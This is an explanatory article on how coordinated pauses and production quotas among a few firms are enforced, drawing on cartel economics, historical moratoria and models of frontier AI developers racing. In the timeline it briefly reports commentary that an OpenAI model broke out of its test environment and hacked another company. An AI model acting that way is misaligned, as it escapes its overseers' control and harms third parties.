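# Enforcing coordinated pauses and production quotas among a few firms, and what carries over to frontier AI developers

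## What coordinated pauses and production quotas are

A coordinated pause is an agreement by several firms to stop a defined activity for a time, or until some condition holds. A production quota limits how much each firm may produce, or how much of some input it may use, in a period. Firms and governments have tried such limits in oil, steel, whaling, refrigerants and soy, and have met much the same problem each time. Every member wants the others to hold back, but would often do better by holding back a little less itself. The problem arose in artificial intelligence (AI) in 2026, when the heads of several companies that build the most capable models said publicly that progress was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone.

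A moratorium is a pause that a profession, an industry or a government declares, whether or not anyone can enforce it. In 1974, a committee of American biologists asked colleagues to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA. A moratorium can also be a coordinated pause. Under Brazil's Soy Moratorium of 2006, the large traders agreed among themselves to stop buying beans from newly cleared Amazon forest, at first for two years.

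In a slowdown, work continues at a lower rate. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is moving more than a hundred staff from capability work to safety and security while smaller-scale research continues, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The standard example of a production quota is OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, which has set ceilings on its member states' crude output on and off since 1982. Members calculate each ceiling from a baseline, which is a past or assessed production level. A waiting period is a fixed time after training in which a developer may not use a new model to build more capable ones. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has set itself a waiting period of 14 days.

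A breach is doing more than the agreement allows, openly or in secret. Monitoring means collecting information on what each firm does, and verification means judging from that information whether the firm has complied. Monitoring doesn't always make verification possible, because a firm can hand over a lot of data that doesn't show whether it has complied.

### Why a small number of firms matters

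An agreement is easier to reach among a few firms because there are fewer pairs that may have disputes to settle before everyone signs. Five firms form ten pairs, while fifty form 1,225. A few rivals also know one another's sites, suppliers and senior people, so each can expect the others to notice a large change in its operations.

Having few firms also makes each breach more serious. Suppose five equal firms each make 20 units and agree to make 16, so the total falls from 100 to 80. If one firm goes back to 20, the total rises to 84, which undoes a fifth of the cut. Among a hundred equal firms, one such breach would undo a hundredth.

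In a race, cheating also brings a different kind of gain. An oil producer that cheats sells some extra barrels, but an AI developer that trains in secret while the others have stopped moves ahead of all of them at once, and may then use the better model to speed up work on the next. The value of that lead depends on how close together the developers are. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, as reported in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If the usual gap is three months (an assumed figure), a firm that worked through a six-week pause would gain half a typical lead. If fifty developers were spread over several years, the same six weeks might move a mid-ranked firm past only one or two others. The response window is the time the other developers have to act before a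 secret breach gives the cheater a lead they cannot close.

But each firm also has some incentive to preserve the agreement. With only five firms, each holds a large share of whatever the agreement protects, so each has more to lose by causing it to collapse than a firm in a larger group would.

### The developers and their compute

A frontier developer is one of the few companies that train the most capable AI models. The main American ones are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI (Grok). Meta also trains large models. Amodei estimates that Chinese developers are rarely more than six to twelve months behind the American frontier.

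All of them run on compute, which Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* describes as the specialised chips, data centres and power needed to train models and run them for customers. These data centres are buildings full of such chips, wired together so that thousands can work on one job. Only a few companies design these chips. Anthropic uses graphics processors from Nvidia and AMD, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, and has signed contracts for roughly $800 billion of further capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

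A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the developer adjusts these numbers so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of text in an enormous body of data. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and training makes the better-graded behaviour more likely. A developer that has stopped pretraining can therefore still improve its existing models through reinforcement learning.

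Training competes with serving customers for the same machines. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, at most 27 percent of that went to serving paying customers and at least 66 percent to training, research and internal use, with free access to Claude making up the rest. A year earlier, up to 44 percent had gone to paying customers. These figures are partly the outlet's estimates, and Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split. A pause or a quota would mainly restrict R&D compute, the capacity a developer uses to make models more capable rather than to serve customers.

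Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If research and development takes two thirds of all compute, that would be about 4 percent of the total, though the week may not have been typical and the two figures may not count the same activities. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* instead gave 6 to 12 percent of computing resources for "safety monitoring". That range seems to mix in a separate figure from the same analysis, the 12 percent of research compute that went to AI-driven research.

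Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI put the overhead of its new safety monitoring at about 20 percent of compute. Monitoring is a different use of compute from research, so comparing that figure with Anthropic's 6 percent doesn't show that OpenAI does three times as much for safety. Anthropic has proposed compute allocation as a public measure of the pace of development, and said it would expect its own numbers to shift if developers coordinated on pacing (*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*).

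*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Moving compute from capability research to safety research delays each new capability, which gives safety knowledge time to build up but also leaves the world exposed for longer at each level of risk. Taking the compute from customers instead doesn't change when capabilities arrive. In the baseline case, an early shift from customers to safety research cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent on a milder starting assumption. The best tested rule that also cuts capability research lowers the probability by at most one more percentage point. This small gain appears to weigh against slowing capability research, but it is weak evidence about a long pause because the regulator in the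 model accepts only a limited delay to any capability. The percentages also come from a calibration, not from any record of accidents.

All these quantities are changing quickly. According to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You), Anthropic's compute spending grows about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. At Anthropic's rate, a cap set at last year's spending would allow about a quarter of this year's spending.

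### From the July letter to the December meeting

The public argument took shape around an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had signed in an early copy. The signatories included senior figures such as Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They did not promise to stop any work themselves. They asked only that the US government support international work on the methods and institutions that would let the world deliberately set the speed of automated AI development.

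In *AI #179 Part 1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the letter was partly a response to the recent news that an OpenAI model had broken out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. The main dates are as follows.

- July 2026: Employees published the letter, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, and by the end of the month the count of signatures had passed 1,290.
- 12 September: Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind backed him the same day.
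- 17 September: Anthropic released its first figures on how much of its research AI performs and where its compute goes.
- 18 September: Four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California over an alleged agreement to slow down.
- Late September: OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models.
- 29 September: President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary text on internal controls and outside auditors, as the Associated Press reported.
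- 26 October: Anthropic filed its share prospectus, which already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in pretraining a new model, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* pointed out.
- 22 November: Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a common yardstick for model capability.
- 30 November: Amodei published a second essay, in which he announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and called for federal legislation.
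- 30 November, some hours later: OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI should exceed human intelligence.
- 3 December: Trump administration officials met the Accord's signatories, who agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA (2026).

None of these entries is a coordinated pause. Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's stop were decisions by single firms, and the September replies to Amodei set no date and no common limit. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reproduced Altman's reply, whose one firm commitment was to admit independent evaluators, now called embedded evaluators, with access like an employee's. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* listed launches by Anthropic, OpenAI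 and Google on 7 and 8 October alone. Launches show little about what a company is training, but these show that the endorsements were far from a halt.

### Who wants what

OpenAI's leaders want the developers to agree on standards. In its statement of 30 November, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to prove their safeguards are sufficient before moving past each of a series of capability thresholds. It described perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word, as the most promising basis for the thresholds. OpenAI bases its argument on its own September pause, which hurt its competitive position and which it undertook without knowing whether other labs worked to comparable standards. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* noted that OpenAI had not specified where the first limit lies, who would check it, or what would happen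 to a lab that ignored it. OpenAI's Pachocki has conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between labs.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building its own successors without human involvement), and pacing of the frontier generally. The speed limit would include a mandatory waiting period of 60 to 90 days. He rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable". His company, Anthropic, has a commercial reason to want rules that bind everyone. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the prospectus as a warning to investors that pacing is only useful if it is industry-wide, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to improve AI. That motive does not make Amodei's argument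 wrong, and it reflects the same competitive pressure that the July signatories described.

Proposals range from voluntary disclosure to an international halt. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each laboratory begin by publishing who inside it has the authority to stop a system, which it can do without anyone else's consent. Contracts and statutes would come later. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban it in the United States, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. Those who want a halt or ban disagree with Amodei mainly about whether anyone can make such systems safe while building them. He believes this is possible, and wrote that Anthropic would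 stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The objection about China is that restraint at home hands the lead to developers abroad. This is a case of leakage, in which activity moves to firms or places outside the agreement. Amodei gives a version of this objection as one of his reasons against a pause. Whether it also defeats a slowdown depends on the size of the lead. If Chinese developers are six to twelve months behind and keep their pace, a six-week delay uses up between about an eighth and a quarter of the lead. The lead could survive one such delay, but not repeated ones unless the United States can slow Chinese developers as well. Amodei argues that it can, by restricting chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with him on this but called Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate".

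The subscribers who sued argue that a joint slowdown harms consumers by lowering the value of what they pay for. They also argue that antitrust law does not let rivals "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reported. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for regulation, as ETV Bharat also reported. That position is closer to Amodei's route than to OpenAI's.

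Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that rules for labs that can afford large legal teams let those labs write the rules and keep competitors out. He also objected that Amodei's plan offers no check on the officials who would control a pause. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reported his remarks with evident approval. His first objection is weaker for a small company that never trains a frontier model, since the rules would not apply to it, and stronger for one that hopes to train one. Tech Trenches objected that outsiders cannot verify the six-week delay, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts.

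## When a firm gains by breaking the agreement

A firm in a pause or quota agreement can comply, or it can break the agreement and hope the others are slow to notice. Economists have studied this choice mainly in cartels, where rival firms agree to limit output or keep prices high. Their basic test compares a firm's profit from cheating for a while with its profit if the agreement lasts.

### The compliance test

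Let C be a firm's profit per period if it complies, D its profit if it breaches while the others comply, and N its profit once the agreement has collapsed, with D > C > N. The discount factor δ is the value today of one unit of next period's profit, so at δ = 0.9 a profit of 100 next period is worth 90 now. δ is also lower when the agreement is more likely to end for reasons unrelated to a breach, so even a patient firm has a low δ if it expects the agreement to end soon.

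A firm that always complies earns C + δC + δ²C and so on, which adds up to C/(1 − δ). Suppose instead that it breaches, the others find out after k periods, and the agreement then collapses for good. It earns D for k periods and N ever after, which adds up to [D(1 − δ^k) + Nδ^k]/(1 − δ). Complying pays if C/(1 − δ) is at least as large as that. After cancelling and rearranging, the condition is

δ^k ≥ (D − C)/(D − N).

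The numerator is the extra profit per period from a hidden breach, and the denominator is the fall in profit when the others find out.

The standard example is Cournot competition, in which firms choose quantities and the market sets the price. Suppose the price falls by one for each extra unit sold, and let m be the gap between the highest price anyone would pay and the cost of a unit. If n firms compete freely, each produces m/(n + 1) and earns m²/(n + 1)². If they agree to split a monopolist's output equally, each produces m/(2n) and earns m²/(4n). A single firm that breaks this agreement does best by producing (n + 1)m/(4n) and earns (n + 1)²m²/(16n²). With these profits, the right side of the test becomes (n + 1)²/(n² + 6n + 1).

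That is about 0.53 for two firms, 0.64 for five and 0.75 for ten. In the five-firm case, a firm that earns 100 by complying would earn 180 by cheating and 56 after the agreement collapses. Cheating is more attractive in a larger group because the cheater can take sales from more rivals. A cheater earns an eighth more than it would by complying when there are two firms, and about three times as much when there are ten.

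A longer detection lag raises the patience that the test demands. The table gives the lowest δ per period at which complying pays.

| Firms | Breach found after 1 period | After 3 | After 6 | After 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

With monthly periods and δ = 0.99 (an illustrative figure), five firms could tolerate a detection lag of more than three and a half years, so quick detection would matter little. If each firm also sees a one in ten chance every month that the agreement will end anyway, δ drops to about 0.89 and the longest tolerable lag falls to under four months, so doubts about whether a pause will last can be enough to end it.

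Passing the test makes compliance possible but doesn't guarantee it. If every firm expects the others to breach, breaching is the best reply at any δ. The example also assumes rather blatant cheating, since with five firms the cheater triples its output. A more careful firm would raise its output by less, gaining less per period but going undetected for longer.

### Telling a cheater from bad luck

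The test takes the lag k as given, but a firm rarely sees its rivals' sales directly. Stigler (1964) built his theory of oligopoly, a market with only a few sellers, on that difficulty. He accepted that such sellers wish to collude, and argued that they often fail because the agreement is hard to police, which he saw as a problem in the theory of information. The typical breach in his account is a secret price cut. One seller offers a customer a discount, and the others see only that the customer has gone. Customers leave for many reasons, so each seller must judge from the pattern of its losses whether somebody is cheating. Collusion therefore works best where buyers reveal the prices they pay, as a government does when it opens sealed bids in public.

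*Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) explains the statistics with a game of dice. Suppose a player who should lose about 15 rounds in 50 loses 20. With a fair die this happens roughly one time in twelve, so it is weak evidence that the die is loaded. Losing 40 rounds in 100 happens about one time in fifty, and losing 400 in 1,000 practically never happens, though the player loses 40 percent of the rounds in each case. For a seller, however, each further round is another month in which a cheater keeps its gains, so waiting for good evidence means accepting a larger k.

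*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Edward Green and Robert Porter, 1984) shows how firms can sustain an agreement when they cannot directly observe whether anyone has cheated. In the model, each firm chooses its output and then sees only the market price, which depends on everyone's output and on random swings in demand. If the price falls below a trigger level, all the firms return to competitive output for a fixed number of periods, then restrict output again. Extra output makes a low price more likely, so with a suitable trigger and a long enough price war, nobody gains by cheating. But a fall in demand sometimes sets off a price war too. The firms know that nobody cheated, since nobody gains by it, but they still have to carry out the price war because cheating would become profitable if they ignored low prices.

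As an illustration, assume that the five Cournot firms above have δ = 0.95, and that a slump in demand sets off a price war in 5 percent of the periods when all comply. If a firm cheats, the chance of a price war rises to 50 percent. The price war must then last at least six periods to deter cheating. A war breaks out on average once in every 20 cooperative periods, so the firms spend about 23 percent of the time in price wars even though nobody cheats. If better monitoring raised the chance of catching a cheater to 90 percent, wars of three periods would be enough, and the firms would spend about 13 percent of the time in them.

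In a pause on AI training, the equivalent of the low price could be a sudden improvement in a rival's models. The improvement might come from a secret training run or from permitted work on an existing model. Reacting to every such improvement would soon end the pause, but members would invite breaches if they ignored them all.

### How cartels have ended

The Joint Executive Committee is an unusually good test of this theory. American railroads formed it in 1879 to control freight rates from Chicago to the Atlantic coast. There was no federal antitrust law yet, so they could run it openly. The committee allotted each railroad a share of the market and collected shipment figures from them every week. Each railroad set its own rates, and its actual share of the traffic depended partly on chance.

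Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, used weekly records from 1880 to 1886 to estimate when the railroads were cooperating and when they were in price wars. Cooperation broke down in 1881, 1884 and 1885. He estimated that, other things being equal, prices were about 66 percent higher in cooperative weeks than in price wars, and the quantity shipped was about a third lower. The cartel recovered after its wars, which fits Green and Porter's temporary punishments better than a permanent collapse. Glenn Ellison (1994) re-examined the records and broadly supported their account, but left open the possibility that some members had secretly cut prices. If they had, the committee had both real cheating and false alarms, and weekly reporting did not prevent either.

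Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow's *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006) reviews the research on many cartels. The average duration across these studies was about five years, but few cartels were close to that average. Many broke up within a year or so, while others lasted for decades. Some ended because members cheated, but more often new firms entered the market or members could not agree on how to adjust the terms when conditions changed. These figures probably overstate how long cartels last, since one that fails within weeks may leave no record.

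New entrants and changing conditions alter C, D and N after the firms have signed, so an agreement that passed the test at the start may fail it two years later even if no firm has become less patient. This is a serious concern for a pause in AI, where the members' compute may quadruple within a year.

Levenstein and Suslow (2011) followed this up in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, a study of modern international cartels. Cartels were less likely to collapse on their own if they had a scheme for members that sold too much to compensate the others, and more likely to collapse if they retaliated against suspected cheats. This may be partly because firms retaliate when a cartel is already in trouble. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the simple theory, in which a firm threatens punishment and never has to carry it out.

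### When cheating buys a lasting lead

In all these cases the cheater's advantage ends with the agreement. A railroad that undercut the others in 1884 was no better at carrying grain in 1885 as a result, and OPEC members that set off price wars by selling extra barrels gained no lasting advantage either. In a technology race the cheater may keep its lead after the agreement collapses, so its profit from then on can be well above the N that the other firms get.

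This quickly weakens deterrence in the five-firm example. At δ = 0.99 a month, those firms could tolerate a lag of more than three and a half years. If the cheater keeps a lead and earns 90 after the collapse, compared with 100 for complying, the longest tolerable lag falls to 11 months. If it earns 100 or more, the punishment leaves it no worse off than if it had complied. The right side of the test is then at least 1, so no δ below 1 is high enough to deter cheating.

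The timing of the reward also matters. An oil producer is paid for its extra barrels at once, while a developer that trains in secret spends money first and profits later. Suppose the hidden work costs x per period for k periods, and the resulting lead then earns the firm N′ per period, more than the C it earns by complying. Complying pays only if x(1 − δ^k) ≥ (N′ − C)δ^k. As the discount factor δ approaches 1, the left side shrinks towards zero, so patience, which helps sustain a cartel, can make a developer more tempted to break a pause.

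The danger of the technology, by contrast, gives firms a reason to want a joint pause. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would probably favour a pause if every competitor paused too, and Amodei agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange. Such a preference makes C larger than N, as in a cartel, but the firms gain by avoiding a disaster rather than by charging a higher price.

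A later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models two firms that each choose how fast to develop, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (full speed). Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only if the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge. Each firm's profit rises with its own progress at a rate α and falls with its rival's progress at a smaller rate β. The firms can agree to develop at speed g, on the understanding that both will race forever if either breaks the agreement.

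Suppose each firm can hide a new model for a time L before deploying it. A firm that cheats by running at full speed for that long gains a lead of L(1 − g). If g = 1/2, six hidden months give it a lead of three months' full-speed progress. The lead lasts because the rival can only match the cheater's speed afterwards. Whether pacing can survive then depends on how dangerous racing is.

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), pacing fails however short the lag, because both firms prefer the race.
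- If it lies between that value and (1 − g)α, pacing can hold as long as the lag stays below a certain maximum.
- If it is higher still, pacing can hold at any lag, because running ahead into danger doesn't pay even for the leader.

Within the middle range, the tolerable lag varies widely. With illustrative values of α = 2, β = 1, g = 1/2 and a discount rate of 3, and a hazard that is constant once capability exceeds safety, raising that hazard from 0.6 to 0.9 increases the longest tolerable lag about sevenfold. Developers who disagree about the danger would therefore disagree about how much monitoring a pause needs, and those who see little danger would need the most monitoring.

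The model probably makes a pause look better than it would be, because it fixes a top speed. A cheater in the model therefore can't use its secret AI model to speed up its own research, though developers say they are close to using AI this way. The model also assumes that an AI model creates no danger until its developer deploys it. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that embedded evaluators could help by revealing internal progress, which shortens L directly.

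Faster detection does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops cannot restart, and its rival learns that it has stopped only after a random delay. If detection is very slow, both firms may race until disaster comes. If it is fast, each firm would like to stop second, once it has confirmed that its rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh also allow for a rival that would never stop. When a firm has moderate trust in the other, somewhat faster detection can destroy an equilibrium in which both stop early, because waiting for proof becomes less risky. Even faster detection restores it. A shared start date for the pause would avoid much of this problem, though the model doesn't include one.

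### Racing among developers in one country

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the temptation to break an agreement. It models three competing labs as they move from a system that can automate machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to spend on capability research. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins all three.

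A lab that arrives a month sooner gains 2.75 percent of its payoff, made up of 0.25 percent through discounting and 2.5 percent through better odds of the prize. Arriving sooner also adds risk, but the lab counts only a third of that risk because two thirds of the loss falls on its rivals. It will therefore accept a month's delay only if the delay cuts the cumulative hazard by three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent. If one rule slowed all three labs together, a cut of 0.25 percent would be enough, because nobody's odds of the prize would change and nobody could pass the risk on to others.

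In the main example, three racing labs put half their compute into research, finish in 18 months and run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. The common rule that is best for the labs extends the time to finish to 69 months and lowers the risk to 6 percent. A rule that can delay the finish by at most a year lowers the risk only to 47 percent.

One lab acting alone reduces the risk far less. If it slows to the common rule's pace, its rivals cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls only to 57 percent. A simple promise by all three would not hold either, since each would gain by speeding up again. The problem worsens with more rivals, as in the Cournot case. With the same prize and the same compute per lab, a lab will accept a month's delay only in return for a hazard reduction of at least 5.0 percent with two labs, 8.3 percent with three and 10.6 percent with four.

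Gan finds that the contest for the prize explains most of the racing, but the way he set the value of a head start weakens this result. He chose whatever value makes racing labs devote half their compute to research, and because discounting and shared risk alone explain little research, the contest had to account for the rest. At that value, a secret six-week lead would raise a lab's chance of winning the prize from 33 to about 36 percent, a modest gain compared with the loss if the pause collapsed. Labs in the model also choose their research share once and never respond to a breach, so the model includes the temptation to cheat but no deterrence.

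Gan also considers the case where labs immediately publish all their capability findings. No lab can then get ahead, so the incentive to race disappears. In practice, publication would be delayed and incomplete, and it would also help foreign rivals.

### A pause between two countries

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines deterrence by modeling a pause agreement between two countries, one of which is six months ahead. It considers first how fast the follower could catch up, then how much time that leaves for a response, and finally what it costs to use that time well.

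The follower progresses through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of the leader's ideas and methods. Diffusion closes about 10.6 percent of the gap each month and supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at the start. If the leader stops, the follower slows down as it catches up because there is less left to copy. With constant research speeds, catching up takes ln(1 + u)/s months, where s is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops. When u is about 4, catching up takes twice the original lead. Gan uses a catch-up time of 12 months, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the model to that figure.

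The response window is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. Gan sets the restart time to zero in the main case. Both countries stop capability research during the pause, but their stock of chips keeps doubling every six months, so a secret programme that begins later runs faster from the outset. The window shrinks from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two years, even though neither country's models have improved.

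To test whether either country would cheat, Gan assumes that each values survival at 1 and strategic control at a further 4, with control shared equally in an open race. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. After the costs of development and delay, a country gets C = 2.5 if both cooperate, D = 3.2 if it breaches and the other doesn't respond, and N = 1.0 in an open race. A country that waits while the other advances gets 0.6, less than in an open race, so it would rather restart once it has found a breach.

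Inspectors make m findings per month on average, so a breach escapes notice throughout a window of w months with probability e^(−mw). Complying pays if this probability is no more than (C − N)/(D − N), or about 0.68. The cartel test, rearranged, sets the same limit on 1 − δ^k, the weight of the hidden period in the cheater's total profit. Gan uses the chance of escaping notice in place of this weight, which depends on the cheater's impatience.

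At the start of the pause, inspectors need only a 32 percent chance of finding a breach within 12 months, or 0.032 findings per month. The required monthly rate rises as the window shrinks. Monitoring at a rate of m findings per month costs each country 27m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating, so m cannot exceed 0.056. The required rate reaches this limit when the window is 6.89 months. Below this critical window, the monitoring needed to deter a breach costs more than cooperation is worth.

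| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed | Affordable (at most 0.056)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

The example can support cooperation until month 18.9, when the window reaches its critical length of 6.89 months. If monitoring costs half as much, the critical length falls to 3.45 months and the example can support cooperation until month 31.8. Cooperation doesn't fail then, because the planned pause lasts 36 months and the scheduled restart would come before a cheater could catch up, so the game no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries can't reach an agreement. If a restart takes two months, the last date for cooperation is month 10.9 instead of month 18.9.

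Deterrence in this sense falls well short of safety. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated would succeed 68 percent of the time. Even if both countries spent their entire gain from cooperation on inspectors, a breach at the start would succeed about half the time. A government might accept those odds if it were sure its rival calculates as the model assumes, but few governments would be that sure.

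Gan models two countries and chose their payoffs without evidence on what survival or control is worth to them. He does not offer the dates as a forecast, and they shift when he changes the assumed risks. With the risks from his simulation (2.3 percent under a full 36-month pause and 80 percent in a race), the leader at first prefers waiting to restarting, so its threat to restart is not yet credible. Cooperation can then be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder version, where full-speed development carries a 25 percent risk, cooperation ends almost immediately. The game also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss, but in the underlying simulation, a leader that waits out the full 36 months and then restarts still finishes before the follower that had passed it.

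The claim that the response window shrinks as compute grows depends less on these inputs than the rest of the argument does. It would also apply to firms, and the model's assumption that compute grows fourfold a year matches the recent rise in Anthropic's compute spending. If the members also stopped adding chips, the window in the model would stay constant.

Gan's cases with more equal rivals are the closest to the American developers' situation. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, and no agreement is possible at the original monitoring cost, though one could begin at half that cost. If the rivals are also equal in capability, any secret progress puts the cheater ahead at once, and the outcome depends on how long a lead must be before the others can't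 recover. If a six-month lead is decisive, the agreement can't start at the original cost. If only a twelve-month lead is decisive, it can hold until month 12.4. Developers who are rarely more than a few months apart would have less time to respond than the countries in the main example, unless their monitoring were much cheaper or a short lead mattered less.

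## Pauses kept up by promises alone

In the compliance test, a firm holds back because it expects to lose something once the others discover a breach. If the others can't react, a cheater keeps earning D, which is larger than C, so it does better by cheating however patient it is. A pause without penalties can therefore last only if something outside the agreement reduces the gain from cheating. Biologists have kept several such pauses, largely because the biologists depended on funders and journals.

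### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from one organism to DNA from another. They could then grow the result, recombinant DNA, inside bacteria, usually on a plasmid, which is a small ring of DNA that a bacterium copies along with its own. Some of them worried that a bacterium that can live in the human gut might carry a dangerous gene out of the laboratory. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, in which they asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment:

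- putting genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins into bacteria that did not already carry them
- joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

For experiments that put ordinary animal DNA into bacteria, they asked only that colleagues think carefully first. Most other genetics went on as before.

The committee had no power over anyone, but its members were giving up work too. Berg had already put off an experiment with a monkey virus. The members also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to draw up guidelines, and NIH set up an advisory committee that October. In Britain, the Medical Research Council told its own scientists not to do the deferred experiments. Berg later recalled that the moratorium held everywhere, but nobody was inspecting laboratories, so we know only that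 no breach came to light.

About 150 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 and ended the general deferral. They replaced it with precautions that were stricter for experiments with a higher estimated risk, and continued to defer only the most dangerous work, such as cloning genes from highly pathogenic organisms. Lawyers at the meeting warned that scientists might be liable for any injuries, and this warning seems to have helped persuade some of the doubters.

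NIH turned these precautions into detailed guidelines in June 1976. It could withdraw funding from a laboratory that ignored them, but it had no such power over private companies. The guidelines also recommended that authors describe their containment measures whenever they published. Biologists earned their reputations mainly by publishing, so a secret experiment was worth little to them until they published it, and an honest description of their methods would then reveal the breach. They therefore gained hardly more by breaking the guidelines (D in the compliance test) than by following them (C).

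This arrangement faced a test in 1977, when a group at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) was racing a Harvard group to clone the rat gene for insulin. The guidelines allowed scientists to use only plasmids that NIH had certified, but early that year the UCSF group used pBR322, which NIH did not certify until July. When the scientists realised that the plasmid was uncertified, they destroyed the clones, repeated the work with a certified one and announced their success in May. The journalist Nicholas Wade reported the breach in *Science* in September, and a Senate subcommittee questioned the scientists in November. NIH did not cut off their funding.

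The rules partly worked, because the group could not openly use its first result. But the public learned of the breach from a reporter, months later, and no outsider could tell how much the forbidden attempt had helped with the permitted one. The matter was still in dispute in the 1990s, when the drug company Eli Lilly argued in a patent case that the university had misled the patent office about which plasmid it had used. A trial judge agreed, but an appeals court reversed him in 1997, ruling that a breach of the NIH guidelines made no difference to whether the invention deserved a patent.

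### Two pauses on influenza research

In 2011, groups led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. After an outcry, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced in January 2012 that they would stop such experiments for 60 days. The researchers continued to study viruses found in nature, and the two groups published their finished papers within months.

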